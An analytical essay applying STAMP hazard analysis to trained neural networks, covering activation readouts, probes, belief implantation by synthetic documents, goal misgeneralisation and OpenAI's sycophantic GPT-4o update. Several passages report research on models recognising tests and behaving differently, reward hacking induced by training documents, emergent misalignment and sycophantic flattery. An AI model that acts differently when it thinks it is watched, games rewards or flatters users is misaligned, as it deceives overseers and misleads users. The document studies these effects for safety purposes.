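Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations and then running the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of this method on an openly available model.

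When the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such a replacement produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in the two larger models tested and 54 per cent in the smallest. Replacing the animal worked only at earlier layers than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number, rather than that the pattern for "ant" already contained a trace of "6".

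In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered several questions. It then gave China's capital, language and continent. The pattern therefore behaves like information about which country is meant, since an instruction to say "Beijing" would not have changed the continent to Asia. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the activations.

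The same researchers found that a readout can show a belief that the model's action doesn't depend on. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The readout had shown "Spanish" in every task, but the model must have used some other record of the language to write the continuation.

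Conversely, the readout missed information that the model was using, at least on these tasks. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no number appeared in the readout. The count appeared only when the researchers asked a question that required it. This is a serious limitation for hazard analysis, because braking or holding the level in a tank may be more like breaking lines than like answering questions. If a readout shows a false belief about the process, engineers still have to alter that belief and see whether the control action changes.

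### Whether the situation is a test

A language model's state estimate may include whether it is being tested. This matters for safety because developers judge a model largely by its behaviour in artificial situations, and a model that detects them might behave differently in real use.

There is good evidence that models register the difference between tests and real use. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish the two. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method in which one program translates activations into English and another translates the English back. In 10 of 16 evaluations, these translations indicated that the model had recognised a test more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most of them the model itself hardly ever said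 so. However, the programs are trained to reproduce the activations, so a translation could allow accurate reproduction and still contain false statements about them.

Anthropic went further with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and suppressed the patterns associated with being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoting the system card, reports that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it. The effects on other evaluations were limited. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes the results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with little change in deception or power-seeking.

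Anthropic offers two explanations for the result in Opus 4.6, which correspond to STAMP's two kinds of flaw. The model may behave better when it registers a test, in which case the control algorithm is at fault, because the model should refuse a harmful request in any situation. Or it may treat signs of an artificial situation as evidence that the user has bad intentions. In that case, suppressing the belief about being tested removed useful evidence and made the state estimate worse, and the model might have refused the same request in real use. Researchers could look for a separate pattern that represents harmful intent and check whether it weakens when they suppress that belief. If the model still registers the harmful intent and helps anyway, the first explanation is more likely.

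The suppression may also have been incomplete. Thezvi reports that it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. We can therefore infer little from a small change in behaviour about how the model would act if it believed the situation was real. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" can bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour, so the effect may depend a lot on which patterns researchers remove.

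cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises how Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the test conversations, a judge concluded from readouts of the model's activations that recognising a test had affected something the model did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, since the judge only interpreted readouts, and the Spanish passage shows that a belief can be in the readout without affecting the output. Anthropic itself allows that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, as Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports.

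### What networks leave out

The experiments so far looked for beliefs about the current situation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts a process well has also learned the laws behind it. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

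The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's, and three didn't include the distance. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

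The choice of question may explain some of this failure. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, but the force on it does, so the positions contain little information about the mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. That wouldn't explain why the distance was missing. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, calls the reason for the failure unclear.

The network's knowledge of dynamics was good enough to predict orbits but useless for a closely related task. Similarly, before Newton, Kepler could predict the planets' motion from the shapes of their orbits without knowing about forces. An engineer who asked whether such a network had a correct dynamics model would need to specify what the model was for.

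Vafa and colleagues also found that networks tend to ignore differences that don't affect their predictions. They trained networks further to output the whole Othello board and found that the wrong boards often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. In another test, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than an untrained one (0.708).

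This finding can be reconciled with the work of Li and colleagues, whose probes recovered nearly the whole board. A probe shows what information the activations contain, while further training shows which information the network readily uses for a new task. Even an error of 1.7 per cent per square amounts to about one wrong square per board. The Othello network can therefore encode most of the board and use it to find legal moves, yet fail to use the board as a single fact relevant to other tasks.

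In a simpler task, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of steps along a line with five positions, where the only illegal moves are steps off either end. Every network learned to predict legal moves perfectly. On a test of whether they gave the same answer for different sequences ending at the same position, the transformer scored 0.48, and a network that carries a memory from step to step scored 0.78. The transformer can recompute the position from the whole sequence each time, so keeping track of it may be less necessary. A state estimate might therefore be easier to find in networks that can't access their past inputs.

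A distinction that makes no difference in training can still matter for safety. Suppose that engineers train the landing network in a simulator whose leg sensors never give false signals. "A leg sensor is on" and "the lander is on the ground" are then true at the same times, so the network can perform well in training without distinguishing them. A probe trained on the same simulated descents can't distinguish them either. On a real descent like that of the Mars Polar Lander, the probe might report "on the ground" when the network represented only that a leg sensor was on. Engineers would have to add descents with false signals to the tests to find out which of the two the network represents.

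### Which flaws engineers can check

The Handbook lists four sources of a flawed process model. Readouts and interventions are most useful for one of them, in which a controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it. Engineers can compare the network's inputs with the belief they read out, then correct that belief and see whether the action improves. When the feedback itself was wrong, late or missing, they can usually tell from a record of the inputs without looking inside the network.

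A probe can hide an error even in a state estimate. Suppose braking controllers A and B each have an activation equal to the logarithm of the estimated odds of an obstacle. A's prior odds are ten times too low, so its activation is always about 2.3 lower than B's. Engineers train a linear probe for each controller on roads where they know whether there was an obstacle. Training maximizes each probe's accuracy, so the constant $c$ is 2.3 higher in A's probe than in B's, which cancels A's error. For the blurred shape, both probes give the true odds of 1:200, although A acts on odds of 1:2,000.

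Engineers could identify A's mistake from the difference in $c$ if they knew which activation value represented even odds of an obstacle. But activations in a trained network have no fixed units, and engineers may be able to learn from later layers only the value at which the controller starts to brake. That value reflects both the odds of an obstacle and the weight given to a collision. A probe can therefore show that a network distinguishes a clear road from a blocked one, but usually not the probability it assigns to an obstacle.

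These checks work best on networks trained in games and simulators, where engineers always know the true state and can label as many examples as they like. In large language models, researchers can also test whether one edit has the right consequences for many questions. However, the method of Gurnee and colleagues mostly finds concepts that the model can express in a single word. A controller with a single fixed task is harder to interpret, because engineers may change its action with an edit and still not know whether they changed a belief or a target. People outside the company that built a network often can't run these checks because they can't access its activations.

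A wrong dynamics model is harder to check than a wrong state estimate. If a network infers during a run that the car's brakes are worn, a probe may find that estimate in its activations. But if training left a false assumption in the weights about how far a car travels under full braking, that assumption may never appear as a separate pattern. Engineers can still look for its effects in the network's predictions, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces. Correcting an activation would help only for that one run, so a lasting correction has to change the weights, which also contain the rule for when to brake.

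## Whether knowledge can be changed without changing decisions

Suppose controller A is a trained network that brakes too rarely because it underestimates how common obstacles are. Engineers train it further on data with the right proportion of obstacles. If this changes only the odds, from 1:1,000 to the correct 1:100, the network will brake for any reading with a likelihood ratio above 0.1, instead of 1. But suppose the engineers measure a threshold of 0.05. The training may have overshot and moved the odds to 1:50, or it may have corrected the odds and also doubled the weight the network gives to a collision.

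Correcting a network's belief should change what it does, so engineers have to check that it applies its old decision rule to the new belief, not just that its actions stayed the same. Repairing the rule should leave the network's knowledge unchanged. Engineers can test this without finding where the network stores a belief, which is an advantage because there may be no such place.

### An argument against separate beliefs

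Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that networks of a certain kind have no individual beliefs. They begin with how people explain one another's actions. For example, Alice went to her office wanting both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either wish could have led her to go, but people assume that there is a fact about which one did. People also assume that someone can lose a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

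Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumptions that beliefs and desires are distinct states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause an action on one occasion and play no part on another.

Their second premise is about networks in which the information about any one fact is spread widely over the weights and no single unit stands for anything in particular. They also require that researchers offer the network as an account of thinking itself, because a network that only implemented some other account would give no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

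As an illustration, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 sentences as true or false, among them "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". It had 16 inputs, four intermediate units and one output, with 73 weights including the constants. Many weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to store many sentences. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could find no group of differences to identify with the belief that fish have eggs.

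The argument concludes that beliefs don't exist if human memory works like these networks. A much weaker conclusion would still cause trouble for STAMP. An analyst who writes "flawed process model" is naming a false belief as a cause of the unsafe action. That phrase explains nothing if nobody can tell which belief caused a network's action.

### What the argument leaves open

One of the replies Ramsey and colleagues discuss is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activations the network produces when it judges the sentence "Dogs have fur". They answer that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears with the input that caused it. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably hadn't thought about it today.

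Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows for both active beliefs and beliefs that a network merely holds. An active belief would be in the network's activations, and a merely held one would be in its weights, as a disposition to produce the right activations. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered dispositions. They object that a network's disposition to respond to one sentence can't be separated from its disposition to respond to another, so nobody can say that one was active while the other was idle.

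Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs without being built around them, though he refers readers to Ramsey and colleagues for the opposing case. He also proposes a looser category that includes the states of a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. *Folk psychology and cognitive architecture*, a reply to Ramsey and colleagues, compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which exist even if a science has no category for middle-sized objects. These points make it easier to accept that networks have beliefs in the undemanding sense STPA needs, but they don't show that engineers can repair those beliefs one at a time.

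A more damaging reply is that the networks Ramsey and colleagues describe may store facts separately in some hidden code. They concede that they can't rule this out and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on their critics. Researchers have since produced some of that proof for beliefs in use by editing activations, for example to replace "France" with "China". Evidence about stored beliefs has to come from changing the weights.

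A belief can sometimes be changed without changing the decision rule, even if it is spread over every weight. Suppose a driving network computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, in tens of metres. Its output for the input (1, 1) is its estimate of how far the car travels under full braking, which is a belief about dynamics. Its output for (1, −1) is the extra distance to keep as a margin, which is part of the decision rule. With $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, the outputs are 40 and 20 metres. If the car actually needs 60 metres to stop, engineers can set the weights to 4 and 2. This raises the estimated braking distance to 60 metres and leaves the margin at 20, although both weights have changed and both contribute to each output.

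This only works if the network has enough weights for the number of answers that must stay the same. If the same two weights also determine the answer to a third question, with the input (1, 0), that answer changes from 30 to 40 metres whether it should or not. Large networks have billions of weights, but they also store a very large number of facts. Training also doesn't favour the change that leaves all other answers the same, unless engineers include examples that penalise side effects.

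Comparing the two sentence networks can't show whether such a change was possible. Ramsey and colleagues describe training the 17-sentence network the same way as the 16-sentence one, rather than training the 16-sentence one further on the new sentence. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually differ in many of their weights after training, even if they learn the same sentences.

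### Training on documents that assume a fact

Early attempts to change single facts in language models altered the weights at one chosen place. Chalmers describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests the edit changed more than a phrase. But it didn't change the model's response to a prompt that started from the city. When researchers gave the model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

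A different method trains large language models (LLMs) on many documents that take the new fact for granted. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model extracted key facts from the description, listed kinds of document that might mention them, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary text.

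The facts were false because Wang and colleagues wanted to test how well this training can give a model false beliefs, which could, for example, replace its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Some were wrong outcomes for events after the model's original training data ended, such as the safe landing of an airliner that actually crashed at Muan in South Korea. Some were false accounts of earlier events, and others were egregiously false, such as the claims that gravity weakens with the cube of distance or that the results of arithmetic depend on location.

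Wang and colleagues gave the trained models a series of tests, each harder for a false belief to pass. They began with multiple-choice questions about details of the false fact, then offered the true and false versions side by side, then asked open questions. Finally, they showed the models full descriptions of both versions and asked them to reason about which was more likely. The models answered as if a wide range of the false facts were true. On the last test, belief declined with each less plausible category of facts, and the models did not adopt the most egregious ones.

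The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve a physics problem, yet identified the correct law when given both. An old belief can apparently survive beside its replacement, and the context determines which one the model uses. If an engineer replaces a false belief with a true one, the false one might therefore come back in a situation that the tests didn't include.

Some of the high scores also mean less than they seem to. The researchers picked surprising real events, so the original model sometimes already found the false version more plausible. The scores on open questions about events leave out the cases where a model declined to answer, which were about 20 per cent for the trained models and about 50 per cent for the original model.

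### How deep the new beliefs go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with editing the weights directly and with putting the false fact in the prompt. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They added a category of subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

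The researchers first checked whether the model used the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true fact or the false one, and ambiguous answers were left out. Prompting and document training both passed in most cases, though less often on tasks involving egregious facts. Direct editing mostly failed.

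The oven code is good evidence for independence. The documents resembled articles and textbooks, so they gave the model little training in programming ovens. It could already write such a program and use the standard temperature, and it applied this procedure to a new number. Engineers would want a repair to a process model to work this way.

The researchers then challenged the belief in three ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning didn't correct the belief either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at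 length, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) to think. It noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the methods by training models on documents together with a prompt that states the fact. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the belief was still easier to overturn by argument than one trained into the weights.

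Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model. They combined these with 20 facts they hadn't implanted, trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested whether the probes could classify the last. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

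Detecting an implanted fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. Still, implausible facts did worst on nearly every test. This should be encouraging for repairs when the truth fits with everything else a model has learned, but less so when the truth is surprising, as it often is in accidents.

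### Side effects of a new fact

Wang and colleagues report two results that bear directly on the decision rule. First, they trained models on wrong information about hazardous subjects to obscure what the models knew. The models then almost always gave the wrong information, even when users tried to get around their safeguards, and their other abilities and safety behaviour were unaffected. Second, they gave false beliefs to models that already pursued harmful aims, which led the models to act in ways that made them easier to catch. STAMP's distinction predicts this pattern, in which a new belief changes the action but the aim stays the same. Wang and colleagues present this second result as a proof of concept in a simple setting.

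Slocum and colleagues had to adjust their training to achieve this independence. Models trained only on the synthetic documents mentioned the new fact when answering unrelated questions, so training meant to change a belief had also changed their decisions about what to include in an answer. To prevent this, the researchers put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

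Other beliefs can change as well. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares a model with about 3 billion weights and one with about 8 billion. In the smaller model, related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but so did some control beliefs, which should have stayed the same. In the larger model, the control beliefs mostly stayed the same, but the related beliefs didn't always change. An engineer correcting a braking distance could run into either problem. The correction might also change the network's beliefs about steering, or it might not carry over to braking on wet roads.

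All of these facts were about the world outside the model. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs, which concern what one ought to do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, which comes closer to testing such beliefs. The political shift weakened as questions moved further from the original topics, but the training still affected the models' behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. Political opinions mix claims about the world with preferences, so this result can't show which of the two caused the change in behaviour.

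### When a description becomes a rule

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that a statement of fact can directly change a model's conduct. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend. They trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this but contained no examples of it. The model then did it more or less often, depending on the documents. They describe the work as preliminary.

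A brake computer that acquired the belief "brake computers often brake late" would have no reason to brake late, and the same would be true of most controllers. But developers train a language model to answer as a particular character, and a description of that character is also an instruction for playing it. The distinction between belief and rule may therefore hold for facts about ovens but not for facts about the model itself. STAMP's process model mainly concerns the process under control, so engineers who correct only beliefs about that process are more likely to leave the rule unchanged.

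The effects of training on conduct can spread even further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on answers containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, but also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when given general requests unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

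In the controls, training on secure code made no difference, so further training alone wasn't the cause. The educational version still contained security flaws, so exposure to flawed code wasn't enough either. It differed in the apparent reason for writing the code, since giving insecure code to someone who needs it for a lesson is helpful and slipping it into ordinary work is not. One explanation is that the training taught the models what kind of assistant they were, and they then behaved like that assistant everywhere.

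In this result, training changed the model's decisions in one area, and the side effects were changes to its decisions in other areas. People often cite it as evidence that nobody can change one thing in a network without changing others, but it is weaker evidence that changing decisions also changes knowledge. Researchers could test this by asking the retrained model whether a piece of code is secure or a piece of advice is dangerous. If it still answered correctly but gave the dangerous advice anyway, its decision rule would have changed while its knowledge stayed the same. That would support the separation of the two, even though the rule had changed far more than anyone intended.

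Checking the content of training data may not be enough to prevent such effects. *Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers had a model with a preference for owls continue lists of numbers. After they trained GPT-4.1 on these lists, its answer when asked for its favourite animal changed from "dolphin" to "owl". The lists contained no facts about owls. If engineers use a copy of a model to write the documents that will correct it, those documents might pass on some of the copy's preferences along with the facts.

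### The old bird names

In December 2025, *Weird Generalization* reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Afterwards, the model answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Either of STAMP's components could have changed. If the process model now contains the wrong date, the fault is there, and the old-fashioned answers are sensible given that date. If it still contains the right date, the fault is in the control algorithm, which has learned to answer like a nineteenth-century writer.

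A false date would be an unusual state estimate, because training would have stored it in the weights and the model would start every conversation with it. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, similarly gets a false state estimate from a fixed setting when pilots restart it in the air.

Researchers could better distinguish the two explanations by asking for a number, such as how many years ago the French Revolution began. The wording of the answers fits both explanations, and so does calling the telegraph a recent invention. If the model answers 237, it has the date right and only its manner has changed. If it answers about 60, it may believe that the year is around 1850, or it may be imitating a writer of that time very thoroughly.

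The researchers could distinguish a belief from an imitation by stating today's date in the prompt. A model that had been mistaken should accept the correction and start giving modern answers, while one that had learned to imitate a style should acknowledge the date and keep answering as before. This resembles giving braking controllers A and B the true odds of an obstacle. But Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs can withstand correction, so the researchers should also tell the model that its recent training was misleading and ask what it really believes. Prompted models often dropped their false claims when asked this way.

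As a further check, researchers could give the model a practical task, such as asking whether it is safe to take a medicine that expired in 1990. A model that wrongly believes the date is long before 1990 should reason that 1990 is far in the future, even if it is asked to write in plain modern English. If researchers can find a pattern in the activations that represents the current year, they can correct it and see whether the old-fashioned answers stop.

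These tests may well disagree, as they did for cubic gravity. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, suggests why. Its author thinks that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. If so, whether the model believes it is 1850 would have no single answer. Engineers could still ask in which situations it acts as if it were 1850, and a repair would have to cover all of them.

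### Testing a repair

Engineers who retrain a network to correct either its process model or its control algorithm have to test the other as well. Suppose they retrain the landing network on descents in which the leg sensors give false signals, to teach it that a signal doesn't always mean touchdown. It now keeps its engines on at 40 metres. It may have learned to tell false signals from real ones, as they hoped, but it may instead have learned to ignore the leg sensors, or to wait longer before stopping an engine for any reason. These three networks would behave alike on the new descents.

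They would differ when the lander really touched down. A network that waits or ignores the legs would be dangerous in a new way, because engines that keep firing after contact can overturn the lander. So the engineers need to rerun the ordinary landings that the network handled correctly before. If they then train it to stop its engines faster, they need to rerun the false signals too, because the faster response may have made it more likely to treat any signal as the ground.

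Engineers working on the Mars lander's successor could read the program to find out what else used the variable they were resetting. With a network, they have to rely on tests, which they choose based on what they expect to go wrong. For a network that only lands spacecraft, they can at least vary the altitude, speed and sensor readings systematically. A language model's tasks are much more varied, and a team that had trained one only on code would have had little reason to check its replies to general questions.

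## Whether "flawed design" applies to logic that nobody wrote

After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, JPL's board could point to a sentence that engineers had left out of the software requirements. Suppose the landing network also stops its engines at 40 metres, and experiments on its activations show that it registers correctly that it is still in the air. In STAMP's terms, its control algorithm is inadequate. But there is an argument against calling this a design flaw:

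1. A design flaw is a flaw in something that a designer chose.
2. No designer chose the rule that a trained network follows.
3. Therefore, that rule has no design flaw.

If the argument is sound, an analyst who finds an unsafe rule has nowhere to record its cause, because the Handbook's list of causes covers only algorithms that somebody specified. Whether the argument is sound depends on what STAMP means by "design" and on how much people decide when they train a network.

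### Flaws without an author

Leveson's 2004 classification of control flaws includes control algorithms whose design does not enforce the safety constraints. She lists three causes: flaws in the process that created the algorithm, a change in the controlled process without a matching change in the algorithm, and incorrect modification or adaptation. She does not mention a designer in any of them. A change in the controlled process can make an algorithm inadequate even if nobody made a mistake when writing it.

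Leveson applies the classification to people and organisations as well as software, although her commentary describes some algorithms as "inadequately designed originally", which suggests that somebody designed them. She writes that people's control algorithms can become inadequate through "natural adaptation". For example, a driver who has gradually got used to braking late has a control algorithm that nobody wrote and that is worse than before.

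Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case at the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator often broke, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas think the best solution is to add the missing movement to the simulator. The pilots had presumably learned from experience when to ease off the brakes. Leveson and Thomas find a design flaw in the simulator without asking who wrote the pilots' rule for braking.

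The first premise makes more sense if the purpose of an investigation is to hold someone responsible. Leveson separates that purpose from preventing the next accident, and expects STAMP to be of little use in lawsuits because it doesn't assign blame to a particular person or group. But an author also helps with prevention, because they can explain the reasons for a rule. Nobody can give a reason why the landing network stops its engines at 40 metres. Without an author, investigators have less evidence about the flaw, but that doesn't show that there is no flaw.

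Another difficulty for networks is that Leveson's classification lists "flaws in creation process" twice, once under control algorithms and once under process models. The two entries can lead an analyst of hand-written software to different documents, but a single training process creates both a network's rule and the knowledge that rule uses. Recording a flaw in creation therefore doesn't identify whether the rule or the knowledge is wrong.

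### What people choose when they train a network

The second premise is true if choosing a rule means working it out in advance. But people choose the score that training improves, the examples or simulator, the structure of the network and the tests it has to pass, and they decide whether to use the result. If engineers train ten landing networks and install the one that does best in tests, they have chosen its rule without devising it or knowing everything about it, much as a buyer chooses a car.

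A defender of the argument could reply that these choices don't determine the rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* explains that two sets of weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and that chance, such as in the random starting values, can decide which set training produces. Suppose only one of the ten landing networks treats a false leg signal as touchdown. The engineers made the same choices for all ten, so those choices can't explain why only this network has the flaw.

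The engineers' choices explain how a network with this flaw could end up on the spacecraft. Neither their simulator nor their tests ever produced false signals, so nothing in their procedure favoured the nine good networks over the bad one. This omission is a design flaw even by the first premise, since people chose the simulator and the tests. The rule itself is flawed in Leveson's sense, because it fails to keep the engines on until the lander is down. An analyst can use "flawed design" for either, but engineers can directly change only the simulator and the tests.

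### What could count as the specified algorithm

The Handbook also distinguishes a flaw in the specified algorithm from an implementation that departs from it. To apply this distinction to a neural network, an analyst has to decide what the specification is.

Strictly speaking, a specified algorithm defines how to get from inputs to actions, and only the weights do that exactly. If the weights are the specification, the implementation is flawed when the software running the network multiplies them incorrectly or, to fit them on a small computer, rounds them too coarsely. Engineers should check for such faults, but on this reading anything the network learned wrongly is a specification error.

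The specification could instead be the score and data that people gave the training process, or a written statement of how the controller should behave. STPA already produces such statements. Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, for example that the brake computer must command braking within a set time after touchdown. Because a constraint specifies what a controller must do but not how, it can apply unchanged to a network.

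Companies that develop language models write longer statements of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out intended behaviour, including which instructions a model should follow when they conflict, and gives examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and names people, rather than the model, as its main audience. Such a statement needs interpretation too. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used a language model to grade answers to 596 test prompts. They gave the grader the Model Spec and a short note for each prompt on what would count as compliance, because the notes made its grades more accurate.

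A simple game from *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how much the choice of specification matters. An agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but each destroy the next monster that attacks. The agent should collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields, so it got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games.

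| What counts as the specification | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The reward | Implementation: the reward was right, but the agent learned something else |
| The reward and the training games | Specification: short games hardly ever show what to do without monsters |
| A written statement, such as "collect apples and avoid monsters" | Implementation: the agent departs from the statement |
| The weights | Specification: the program runs the weights correctly, but they encode the wrong rule |
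| Nothing | Neither heading applies |

The choice between "wrongly specified" and "wrongly implemented" is only a choice of words here, because the same repair works either way. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

Sometimes a written instruction and the examples supplied with it don't settle the same questions. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers asked Gopher, a large language model, to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. They instructed the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, and included ten sample dialogues in the prompt, each with exactly two unknowns. When they gave it $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" This was wrong according to the instruction, but the examples alone also fit the rule of always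 asking at least one question before answering.

*Goal Misgeneralization* offers more precise terms than "wrongly specified" for such cases by distinguishing three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. If the ideal and design objectives differ, the designers have misspecified the goal. If the design and revealed objectives differ, the goal has misgeneralised, as may have happened with the agent that ran past the coin.

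The boundary is still not entirely fixed. *Goal Misgeneralization* attributes misgeneralisation to underspecified feedback, meaning feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals. It adds that both problems can occur in one system, when designers express a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from what they expressed.

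The distinction affects how OpenAI would repair InstructGPT, a language model it trained on people's judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. *Goal Misgeneralization* considers two explanations. Training may have included few harmful questions, so the model learned to give informative answers to everything. In that case, more examples of harmful questions should help. Alternatively, the judges may have preferred the harmful answer, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. More examples with the same judgements would then make the model worse, and OpenAI would need to change its instructions to the judges. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges had often disagreed on such questions, which leaves the cause unclear. To settle it, one would need to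 know which questions the judges saw and which answers they preferred, which redefining "specification" would not reveal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published enough about one faulty update to compare what it intended, what it rewarded and what it tested. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

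The Model Spec dated 11 April, two weeks before the update, had a section against sycophancy. It required that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that feedback on a user's work be constructive. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI classes a reply that only praises the poem as a violation, because it doesn't mention the pattern. Judged by this document, the intended behaviour was right and the update implemented it wrongly. However, OpenAI cautions in the Model Spec that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

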